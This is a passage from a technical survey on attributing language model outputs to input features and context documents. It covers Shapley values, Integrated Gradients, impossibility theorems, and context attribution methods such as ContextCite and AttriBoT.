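Even a method built on the right formula may not satisfy the axioms exactly. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and 30 sentences have more than a billion, so researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) tested two estimators on inputs with 802 parts, either on average or in total across the test set. Even KernelSHAP, which satisfies the axioms in expectation, did not satisfy them exactly in any test.

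Naudot and colleagues show that sampling the model's answers can also break completeness. If the same set of documents yields different values on two occasions, terms that should cancel no longer do. Storing the first value for each set and reusing it restores the axiom.

### Integrated Gradients

For features that vary continuously, such as the numbers that represent a token, a gradient is a cheap measure of influence. Sundararajan and colleagues show how it can fail with this function:

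f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The output therefore rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2. But f is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and x gets no credit, even though x alone produced the change.

Their remedy is Integrated Gradients, the method behind Steerling-8B's input scores, which averages gradients along the way from the baseline to the input. To derive it, let x′ be the baseline, and let α run from 0 to 1 along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate:

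df/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), the total change. The right side has one term for each feature, and the integral of that term is the feature's score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

Completeness follows because the terms add up to the total. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

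Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all the axioms above, but they can disagree. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁. The Shapley value moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single step, and the minimum rises only after both have moved, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

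They also claimed that only "path methods", which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so the theorem doesn't apply. To repair the claim, they added an axiom that forbids negative scores whenever the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The repaired theorem, for smooth models, still allows any average over routes on which no feature reverses direction.

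### What the axioms force on nearly linear models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. Their argument splits a smooth function into a constant, a linear part and a curved remainder. A constant depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom gives every feature zero for it. In the linear part, each term depends on one feature, so completeness and the dummy axiom together fix that feature's score. Linearity then adds up the pieces:

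φ(x, f) = gradient × (x − x′) + the scores for the remainder

With a baseline of zero, the first term is "gradient times input", an older method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. For features between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the vector of scores for the remainder has length at most L × d × M / 2. Here d is the number of features, M measures how strongly the function curves, and L limits how much the scores can change when the function's values change slightly. If the model is linear, M is 0 and every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same scores.

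We learn little from the bound when a model is strongly curved. In a smoothed version of the ReLU example, gradient times input still gives about 0 and Integrated Gradients about 1. A model's response to documents that duplicate or complement each other is also far from linear, because the effect of one depends on the other. The axioms therefore settle the scores where the model is close to linear and attribution is easy, but methods can still disagree elsewhere. Satisfying the axioms can also be a handicap. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model.

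Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping linearity, adding a continuity condition and dropping the rest. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the first feature gets a score only if its value lies within the box, and the score is the length of the box along the second feature. The reasoning is that if the box covers almost the whole range of the second feature, being inside it depends mainly on the first. They then approximate a model by many small boxes, add up the scores and let the boxes shrink. The result is:

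φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies over its whole range. The construction replaces the arbitrary choice of a baseline with an arbitrary choice of scores for the boxes, and other scores lead to other methods. This version violates the dummy axiom. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the second feature has no effect, yet its score is always ½.

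### What the axioms leave open

Completeness requires a baseline because, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau show, it otherwise contradicts the dummy axiom. If a model always outputs 5, its output depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom requires every score to be zero, but completeness without a baseline requires the scores to add up to 5. The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Naudot and colleagues use the empty prompt, but it is still a valid input and can produce an answer. For images, a common baseline is an all-black picture, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even in a photograph of a blackbird.

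The choice of baseline matters just as much for documents. If the baseline is an empty context, a document naming Berlin as Germany's capital can score at most 0.04, because the model already gives the answer a high probability without it. If the baseline instead replaces the document with one naming Bonn, and this lowers the probability to 0.30, the Berlin document can score almost 0.70. Both scores can satisfy every axiom, because they measure the document's effect relative to different baselines.

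The axioms also don't determine how to divide the input into sources. Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 0.97 whenever the input contains at least one complete statement of the answer, and 0.05 otherwise. If documents A and B each contain a complete statement, each gets a score of 0.46. If B's statement spans two sentences and we count those sentences as separate sources, A's score rises to 0.61 and each sentence gets 0.15, so B's total falls to 0.31, even though the model and the text are unchanged. Adding an exact copy of A as a third document has a similar effect: A and its copy get 0.61 between them, and B gets 0.31. This is a serious problem for payment schemes, which could reward publishers for duplicating their pages.

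Another open choice is which output to score. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients to attribute the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens to the prompt tokens. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens differed considerably, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62 (1 would mean identical rankings). One reason is that a token's probability depends on the logits of competing tokens as well as its own. A passage could raise the answer's logit but lower its probability by raising a rival's logit even more.

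The choice of scale can even determine whether two documents complement each other. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.001 without documents, 0.03 with either one and 0.90 with both. On the probability scale, the pair has a weight of 0.84, so the documents seem to work mainly in combination. On the log scale, the pair's weight is zero, because each document multiplies the probability by 30 whether or not the other is present.

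Finally, some methods fill in a missing feature with other values it might have had, and they need a distribution to draw those values from. The marginal distribution ignores the features that are still present. The conditional distribution uses only values that occur together with them. Janzing and colleagues compare the two with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where both features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input where both are 1, the Shapley values are:

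| Missing features drawn from | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version credits a feature that the model never uses, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The Shapley value still satisfies the dummy axiom for v, since x₂ changes the conditional average, but it violates the axiom for the model itself, which is what most people care about. In a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version gave all seven nonzero scores. They also prove that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, the conditional version gives all features equal scores, whatever the model does. Long documents nearly always meet this condition.

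The marginal version also has a weakness, because it can combine feature values that never occur together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the argument that it may give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated, and adds that changing one feature in the real world may change another. Janzing and colleagues answer that an attribution concerns the model's inputs, which a researcher can set independently, and not the things those inputs describe. This is convincing when the question is what a computation used. If two news sites always carry the same agency report, the text of one predicts the text of the other, but that doesn't mean the model used both.

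### When earlier output becomes input

When a language model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so we have to choose whether to count those earlier tokens as sources. This choice doesn't arise when a model only assigns a label. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" explains why the adjective is "noir". An attribution that includes the model's own earlier words may give them most of the credit, while one limited to the prompt will credit "black".

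To measure how much this matters, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers from the model OLMoE on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen then kept the earlier tokens in place but excluded them from the attribution. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. On average, only 56% of the top five stayed the same.

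Nguyen warns against concluding that the prompt hardly mattered because earlier output tokens received a large share of the attribution, and calls this mistake the "self-attribution fallacy". (The term does not refer to a model's statements about its own sources.) For example, if a summary contains an invented fact, most of the credit might go to the words just before it, but those words may themselves have come from a misread passage in the source document.

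Excluding the earlier tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. If a document leads a model to name a person in its first sentence, the name is already in the text when the model writes the second. Scores for the second sentence then measure only what the document adds once the name is given, and leave out the document's influence through the first sentence. Nguyen therefore proposes reporting five things with every attribution: the score, what stays fixed, which output it explains, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit.

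Whether a method satisfies its own axioms can even depend on what is held fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. As Integrated Gradients moves along a line from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch networks, which makes the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. With 200 steps along the line, the median gap was 47% of that change. When Nguyen made the router keep its original choices, the gap fell to 17%.

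Even with the router free to switch, for 91% of the generated tokens tested, removing the highest-scoring tokens affected the output more than removing tokens in random order. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the scores ranked tokens. A method can therefore violate completeness badly and still identify tokens that matter to the output.

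## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A method can also satisfy completeness and still reveal little about how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a strong version of this claim in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Other impossibility theorems concern rankings that must hold after retraining and statements about how an output could have been different. All of these theorems depend on assumptions, some of which fail when a source is a document that is either in the prompt or not.

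### Inferring a model's behavior from its scores

Bilodeau and colleagues treat attribution scores as evidence in a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly from its current value:

- H₀: the output rises near the input.
- H₁: the output falls near the input.

A test is any rule h that takes the scores and returns a probability of choosing H₁. Two numbers describe how well it does in the worst case:

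specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(scores) among all models for which H₀ is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(scores) among all models for which H₁ is true

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and chooses H₁ with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better:

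specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The core of the proof needs only one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its score to be 1 for both. But near the input, f rises and g falls. A test based only on the score cannot distinguish them. If it outputs "falls" with probability p, it is right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so the test's worst-case accuracy is at most 1/2, and including more models can only lower it.

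This extends to many features if we add the same function of the other features to both f and g. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give those other features no credit for f or g themselves, so by linearity the two models still have the same score for every feature.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models has to be rich enough that a model's behavior near the input doesn't determine its behavior farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline has to lie at least partly outside the neighborhood that the question is about, since otherwise f and g could not differ near the input and still get the same score.

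Attribution scores can therefore fail to guide recourse, which means advice on how to get a different decision. If x is something a loan applicant can change and the output is the chance of approval, the applicant should raise x under f and lower it under g, but can't tell from a score of 1 which to do.

A feature's score doesn't establish whether a model is locally sensitive to it, which matters when checking for spurious features that the model should not be using, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. A function that climbs to 1 by x = ½ and then stays flat also gets a score of 1, although small changes to the feature at the input don't change the output. A function that rises from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0 gets a score of 0, although the output is sensitive to the feature at the input.

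A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value) often did little better than guessing on questions about recourse and spurious features.

### Escaping the theorem

We can infer more from a score if we know more about the model. If we know that the output never reverses direction as the feature increases, we can rule out g, and a positive score means the output doesn't fall. If the model is linear, the score also gives the size of the effect. Neural networks are rarely guaranteed to have either property.

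Another option is to give up completeness. The plain gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes the effect of small changes. It is a poor guide to larger changes, as we saw with the function that rises and then levels off. For a function made of flat steps, such as the output of a decision tree, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of such step functions as an example of a nontrivial but uninformative explanation. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the function could behave, beyond what the prediction already reveals. This is a stronger requirement than faithfulness, because a tautological explanation can be perfectly faithful and tell us nothing. Similarly, the score of 1 for f and g correctly describes the difference between two outputs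 but doesn't determine the local behavior.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer and then querying the model directly. To learn whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output, we can compute the output at 1.1. It is 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, so one extra run answers the question, which no complete and linear score could do. They report that repeated evaluation of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

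The number of model runs needed depends on the question. Suppose we want to know the output everywhere as one feature varies over an interval of length 1, and we know that the output never changes by more than 10 times the change in the feature. If we divide the interval into 100 equal segments and run the model at the center of each, every point is within 0.005 of a tested one, so we know the output everywhere to within 0.05. The same spacing for three features that vary together takes a million runs. If there is no limit on how fast the output can change, no finite number of runs can rule out a narrow spike between two tested values.

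Answering the most common questions about documents takes little compute. Running the model without document A shows whether the answer stays the same, though this may take several runs if the model samples its answers. With ten documents, checking each one takes ten extra runs, and checking every pair takes another 45. Attribution scores can still help decide which runs to try first.

### What changes when a source is present or absent

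The one-feature proof relies on two functions, f and g, that agree at the baseline and the input but differ elsewhere. It fails for a document that can only be present or absent, because there are no other points where the functions could differ. If document A is the only source, the value function consists of two numbers, v(none) and v(A), and completeness makes A's score equal to their difference, which is exactly the effect of removing A. The question about slight increases no longer makes sense, since A cannot be slightly increased.

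A similar problem arises with two documents. Suppose we want to know whether removing document A would lower the answer's probability by more than 0.5. In the earlier pair of cases, every complete and symmetric method gives A the same score, but removing A has a small effect when either document is enough and a large effect when the answer requires both. A test based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so its specificity and sensitivity again add up to at most 1. This argument requires only that the model might behave in either of these ways, so it applies even without continuous features. Language models can both repeat a fact that appears twice and combine facts from two documents.

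Restricting the class of models helps here too. If each document contributes the same amount whichever others are present, its Shapley value equals its removal effect. A weaker restriction still gives a bound. If we know that documents only duplicate one another, each adds less when more of the others are present. A document then adds least when it is added last, and that amount is its removal effect. The Shapley value averages over all positions, so it can't be lower than the removal effect. A score of 0.03 would then guarantee that removing the document lowers the probability by at most 0.03.

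Without that restriction, the guarantee fails. If an answer requires all 30 documents in a set, and together they raise its probability by 0.90, each document gets a Shapley value of 0.03, but removing any one of them lowers the probability by the full 0.90.

We can also give up completeness and report the removal effect itself, which by definition answers the question about removing A. We then no longer account for the whole output.

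### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarizes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because the Shapley value satisfies both. The paper's own theorem concerns a different problem, which arises when retraining a model on the same data changes which feature is most important.

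It applies to collinear features, which are strongly correlated, such as the perimeter and the area of a tumor. Caraker and colleagues consider three requirements for a ranking of features by importance:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
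- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Here, "complete" does not refer to scores adding up to a total, and "faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the model's scores, whether or not those scores accurately describe the computation.

The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order of two collinear features. One model f gives j the higher score, and another model f′ gives k the higher score. Now suppose that a ranking meets all three requirements:

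1. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first. Call that feature j.
2. Because it is stable, it also puts j first for f′.
3. Because it is faithful to f′, it has to put k first, which is a contradiction.

The proof holds for any scoring method, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption is unavoidable when the data and the training procedure treat the two features symmetrically. Either order of the two is then equally likely, so any fixed ranking disagrees with half of the models.

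To find out how common such reversals are, they surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 models made of many small decision trees, changing only the random seed. They then compared the SHAP scores of features whose correlation with each other was above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

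A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so datasets with many features are more likely to count. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that most rankings of most features are unreliable.

Reversals are most likely when two features are both highly correlated and similarly important. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of importance of the largest perimeter and the largest area reversed 48% of the time. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause reversals. In a dataset of Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order stayed stable.

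The effect on individual explanations can be large. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models on them. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason for denial depended on which model was explained.

Their remedy is to average the scores of many retrained models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models lowered the rate of reversals from about 19% to about 4%. This gives up a complete ranking in exchange for stability. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it doesn't give an applicant refused by one model the account of that model they are owed.

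The theorem does not rule out correctly attributing one output of one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit. A trained model has one set of scores, and ranking its features by those scores is faithful in their sense.

Attribution maps that vary with the training seed do not necessarily violate implementation invariance. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that classify electrocardiograms and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained with different seeds. It contrasts this result with implementation invariance, since all the networks performed well. But that axiom covers only models that give the same output on every input, and two accurate networks can differ in their outputs on many inputs or in how strongly they respond to a change. The maps may disagree because the networks work differently, in which case a method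 that gave them all the same map would be unfaithful.

The same could happen with documents A and B, which state the same answer. One training run might produce a model that copies from the first document, and another might produce one that copies from the last. No single ranking of A and B could then be faithful to both models, although each model has a correct attribution of its own. If a publisher's payments depended on attribution scores, its income could shift whenever the developer updated the model.

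There is little evidence so far on how often this happens in language models. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five different seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order of 14.5% of neighboring word pairs was unstable. They call this result preliminary, and with only five models, a pair counts as unstable if even one model disagrees, because that exceeds their 10% threshold. Documents also appear in an order, and if every training run produced a model that favors the first document, the symmetry the theorem relies on would not hold and a stable ranking would be possible.

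### Conflicts between axioms for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income for a refused loan applicant, rather than giving scores. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proposes nine axioms for methods that produce such explanations and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. Every other combination is achievable, except those that fail because one axiom implies another.

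Three of the axioms seem modest. Success requires every input to have at least one explanation. Feasibility requires the explanation E to be part of the input, so that E identifies what would have to change. Sceptical validity requires that changing everything in E, to any other values, changes the decision.

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the conflict between these axioms with a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. Suppose it is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the classifier picks the cinema:

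- Changing only the temperature leads to the beach if the new value is hot, but still to the cinema if it is mild.
- Changing only the activity leads to the mountain if the new value is skiing, but still to the cinema if it is climbing.
- Changing both can lead to a mild day with a friend who likes skiing, which again means the cinema.

Changing a part of this input never guarantees a different decision. A method must therefore leave the input unexplained, use something outside it as the explanation, or give an explanation that may fail.

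This conflict disappears if every source can only be present or absent. A given set of sources can then be changed in only one way, so the phrase "to any other values" makes no difference. If adding or removing some documents changes the decision, those documents together form a valid explanation. When A and B are both present and either alone is enough for the decision, that explanation consists of both.

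The other six conflicts remain. For example, a method can't satisfy Success and Feasibility while also giving the same non-empty explanations to all inputs with the same decision. If the model gives the same answer to a prompt that contains only A and a prompt that contains only B, no non-empty explanation can fit both, because the prompts differ on whether A is present and on whether B is present.

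Amgoud and Cooper show that their axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason is something in the input whose change would alter the decision, while a sufficient reason is something whose presence would alter it. The last column of the table applies each type to a prompt that contains only A. The decision there is whether the model gives the answer.

| Type | What E guarantees | Exists for every input? | Prompt with only A |
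|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Any input without all of E gets another decision | no | none |
| Sceptical necessary | Changing all of E in this input always alters the decision | only if features have two values | A present |
| Global sufficient | Any input that contains E gets another decision | yes | A and B both absent |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but E contains only values new to this input | no | none |
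| Credulous sufficient | Putting E into this input alters the decision | yes | A absent |

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. These always exist, but they guarantee only that a particular change to a particular input changes the output. "Without A, the model would not have answered" is true when the prompt contains only A, but false when it also contains B. Methods with broader guarantees either leave some inputs without an explanation or, like global sufficient reasons, may include facts that were already true of the input, such as the absence of B.

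The special status of present-or-absent sources also depends on deletion being the only permitted change. Suppose we may also replace document A with a paraphrase that gives the same answer. When the prompt contains only A, deleting A removes the answer, but paraphrasing it doesn't. Changing A then no longer guarantees a different output, so A's original wording is not a necessary reason, although the model needed some version of A to answer.

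## How is the influence of each source on a language model's answer measured?

Most methods for measuring a source's influence delete some of the sources, run the model again and compare the probability of the original answer with and without them. A long prompt has too many combinations of sources to try them all, so the methods differ mainly in which deletions they try and how they turn the results into scores.

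### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the value function v with a surrogate, a simpler formula that approximates it. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random subset S, keeping each source with probability ½.
3. Delete the other sources and compute v(S), the probability that the model gives to its original response.
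4. Convert this probability to log-odds, y(S) = log(v(S) / (1 − v(S))).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few dozen subsets.
6. Fit a linear formula to the results: ŷ(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, where the sum runs over the sources i in S.
7. Report the weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

The log-odds in step 4 can take any value, whereas a linear formula fitted to probabilities could predict one below 0 or above 1.

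In their main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations. Step 6 therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights and minimizes:

Σ (y(S) − ŷ(S))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable if a statement depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it usually does. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and few sentences were relevant even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement. Deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from deleting each alone, so a linear formula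 fitted well.

If k of the d sources matter, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to k × log(d). For the same k, doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences would therefore require about 15% more subsets.

If we ignored the penalty and used every subset, each weight would be the average log-odds with the source present minus the average with it absent. This is how much removing the source lowers the log-odds, averaged equally over all subsets of the other sources. With 98 sentences, about 95% of random subsets contain between 39 and 59 of them. ContextCite therefore measures how the model behaves with roughly half of its context and extrapolates to the full prompt that produced the response.

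### Two tests of attribution scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together:

top-k drop = log v(N) − log v(N without the top k sources)

A larger drop means that the method found sources whose removal matters more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about random deletions. For each of m new random subsets, one adds up the scores of the sources that remain and compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

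LDS = ρ( {v(S₁), …, v(Sₘ)}, {ŝ(S₁), …, ŝ(Sₘ)} ), where ŝ(S) = Σ scoreᵢ over the sources i in S

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists have the same order. The LDS therefore measures whether the scores rank the deletions correctly, not whether the predicted changes have the right size.

The evaluation covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose tasks were answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarizing news. On both tests, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat exact removal effects, attention weights, gradients, and the similarity in meaning between a source and the response. More subsets could improve it further. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite was less accurate when the sources were single words, perhaps because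 words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

No method can beat exact removal effects on the top-1 drop, because they identify the source whose removal lowers the log-probability most. Other methods can do better when k is larger. Suppose that documents A and B both state the answer, and that removing a third document, C, always lowers the log-probability by 0.03. Removing A or B alone lowers it by only 0.02, so exact removal effects rank C first and either A or B second. Removing those two documents leaves one copy of the answer. ContextCite also tests subsets that omit both A and B, so it can rank those two highest, and removing both lowers the log-probability by about 2.97.

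### Removal effects at lower cost

Exact removal effects require one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full prompt. The Wikipedia articles in the ContextCite evaluation had 166 sentences on average, so this takes about five times as many runs as ContextCite with 32 subsets. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the cost with four techniques:

- **Caching.** A model processes a prompt from left to right, so its computations for the text before a deleted sentence remain valid. Reusing them saves about half the work in theory and made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice.
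- **Grouping.** The program removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the largest effects and tests single sentences only within those.
- **A smaller model.** The small model scores the large model's response. On one dataset, the removal effects from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. With only one billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.
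- **Shortlisting.** The small model selects the most promising sources, and the large model then scores only those.

Combinations of these techniques can be more than 300 times as fast as the exact calculation. Scoring a response can then take a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the approximate scores identified the sources whose removal had unusually large effects in the large model. At equal accuracy, AttriBoT needed far less computation than ContextCite, but this comparison favors AttriBoT because ContextCite estimates a different average.

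Grouping assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. The two had a correlation of 0.97 in the data, but duplicates break the assumption. If duplicates A and B are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph has almost no effect, and the program may discard both before it tests any sentences.

In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues proved how many model calls are enough to approximate all removal effects at once. They give each token i a weight wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and gradually reduce the attention that the model can pay to the token. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the response under these weights. Near the full prompt, it has a Taylor expansion:

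φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ wᵢ ∂ᵢφ(0) + second-order terms + third-order terms + …

One gradient calculation gives the linear term for every token. The higher-order terms are harder to compute because there are so many of them, so the algorithm estimates them from derivatives along random directions. It directly evaluates the tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

The guarantee depends on a stability condition. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all coefficients of order r, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. For every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1, the coefficients must satisfy:

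‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

The theorem requires α(4) to be finite and uses this bound at B = 4, so the bound shrinks by a factor of four with each order. The condition also limits how many tokens can have large linear effects. If α(4) = 1, at most six can have a linear effect of 0.1 or more.

For a stable model, the number of calls needed for an error of at most ε × α(4), with a fixed chance of success, is proportional to:

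min{ n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε }

For long prompts, this number doesn't depend on the length n. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

That factor is large in the proof. For ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives about 215 calls, but the proof's settings require more than 110,000. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it computes higher derivatives. The theorem therefore describes how the amount of computation grows, but doesn't yet give a practical estimate of how much is needed.

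The experiment was much smaller, using Llama-3.2-1B and one prompt of 12 short texts, only one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues calculated that text's removal effect exactly and estimated the rest with eight random directions. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, but this check kept the decisive text in the prompt. The researchers describe the experiments as a proof of concept and note that exact calculation may be faster with only 12 texts.

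Even a perfect version of this algorithm would still give duplicated documents scores near zero, since those are their true removal effects.

### Shapley-style methods and models that return only text

Linear regression can also estimate Shapley values, which average removal effects over all orders of adding the sources. Kernel SHAP does this by giving a subset with s of the d sources the weight:

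(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

Here C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this weighting with the equal weighting in their own method, ContextCite, which achieved larger top-k drops, especially with few subsets. ContextCite is therefore better at finding sources with a large joint effect, but this result doesn't show that it is better at dividing credit, which is the purpose of Shapley values.

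These methods need the probability of a fixed response, which many commercial models don't provide. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, offer an alternative called MExGen. It lets the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and measures how similar that response is to the original. It then applies one of three scoring methods:

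- The first removes one unit (such as a sentence or phrase) at a time.
- C-LIME fits a linear formula, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at once and so stays close to the full prompt. It uses perhaps five or ten runs per unit, which would mean 490 to 980 runs for 98 sentences.
- L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but varies only the units near the one it is scoring. If B is far from A in the prompt, B is always present when L-SHAP tests A, so A appears unimportant.

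MExGen also works from coarse to fine, splitting only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed units in order of their scores, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. For Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia passages, C-LIME scored 56.4, L-SHAP 57.0 and single removals 54.9. PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based method, scored 38.5. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, single removals were never more than 2.5 points behind the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP, so these more elaborate methods gained little on this test.

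The choice of output measure made a larger difference. When C-LIME explained news summaries, rankings based on text similarity correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on probability. The two measures can disagree when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

### Tracing influence through the model's own words

ContextCite also misses influence that reaches a sentence through the model's earlier output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a document stating that a man was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite attributes little of the age to the document, although the document supplied the birth year.

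Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with a method called CAGE. It treats earlier sentences of the response as sources too, and then passes their credit back to the prompt:

1. Use any existing attribution method to score every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, for its influence on each new sentence.
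2. Replace negative scores with zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 for each new sentence.
3. Multiply the scores along every chain that leads from the prompt to the sentence of interest, and add up the results.

If A is the matrix of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

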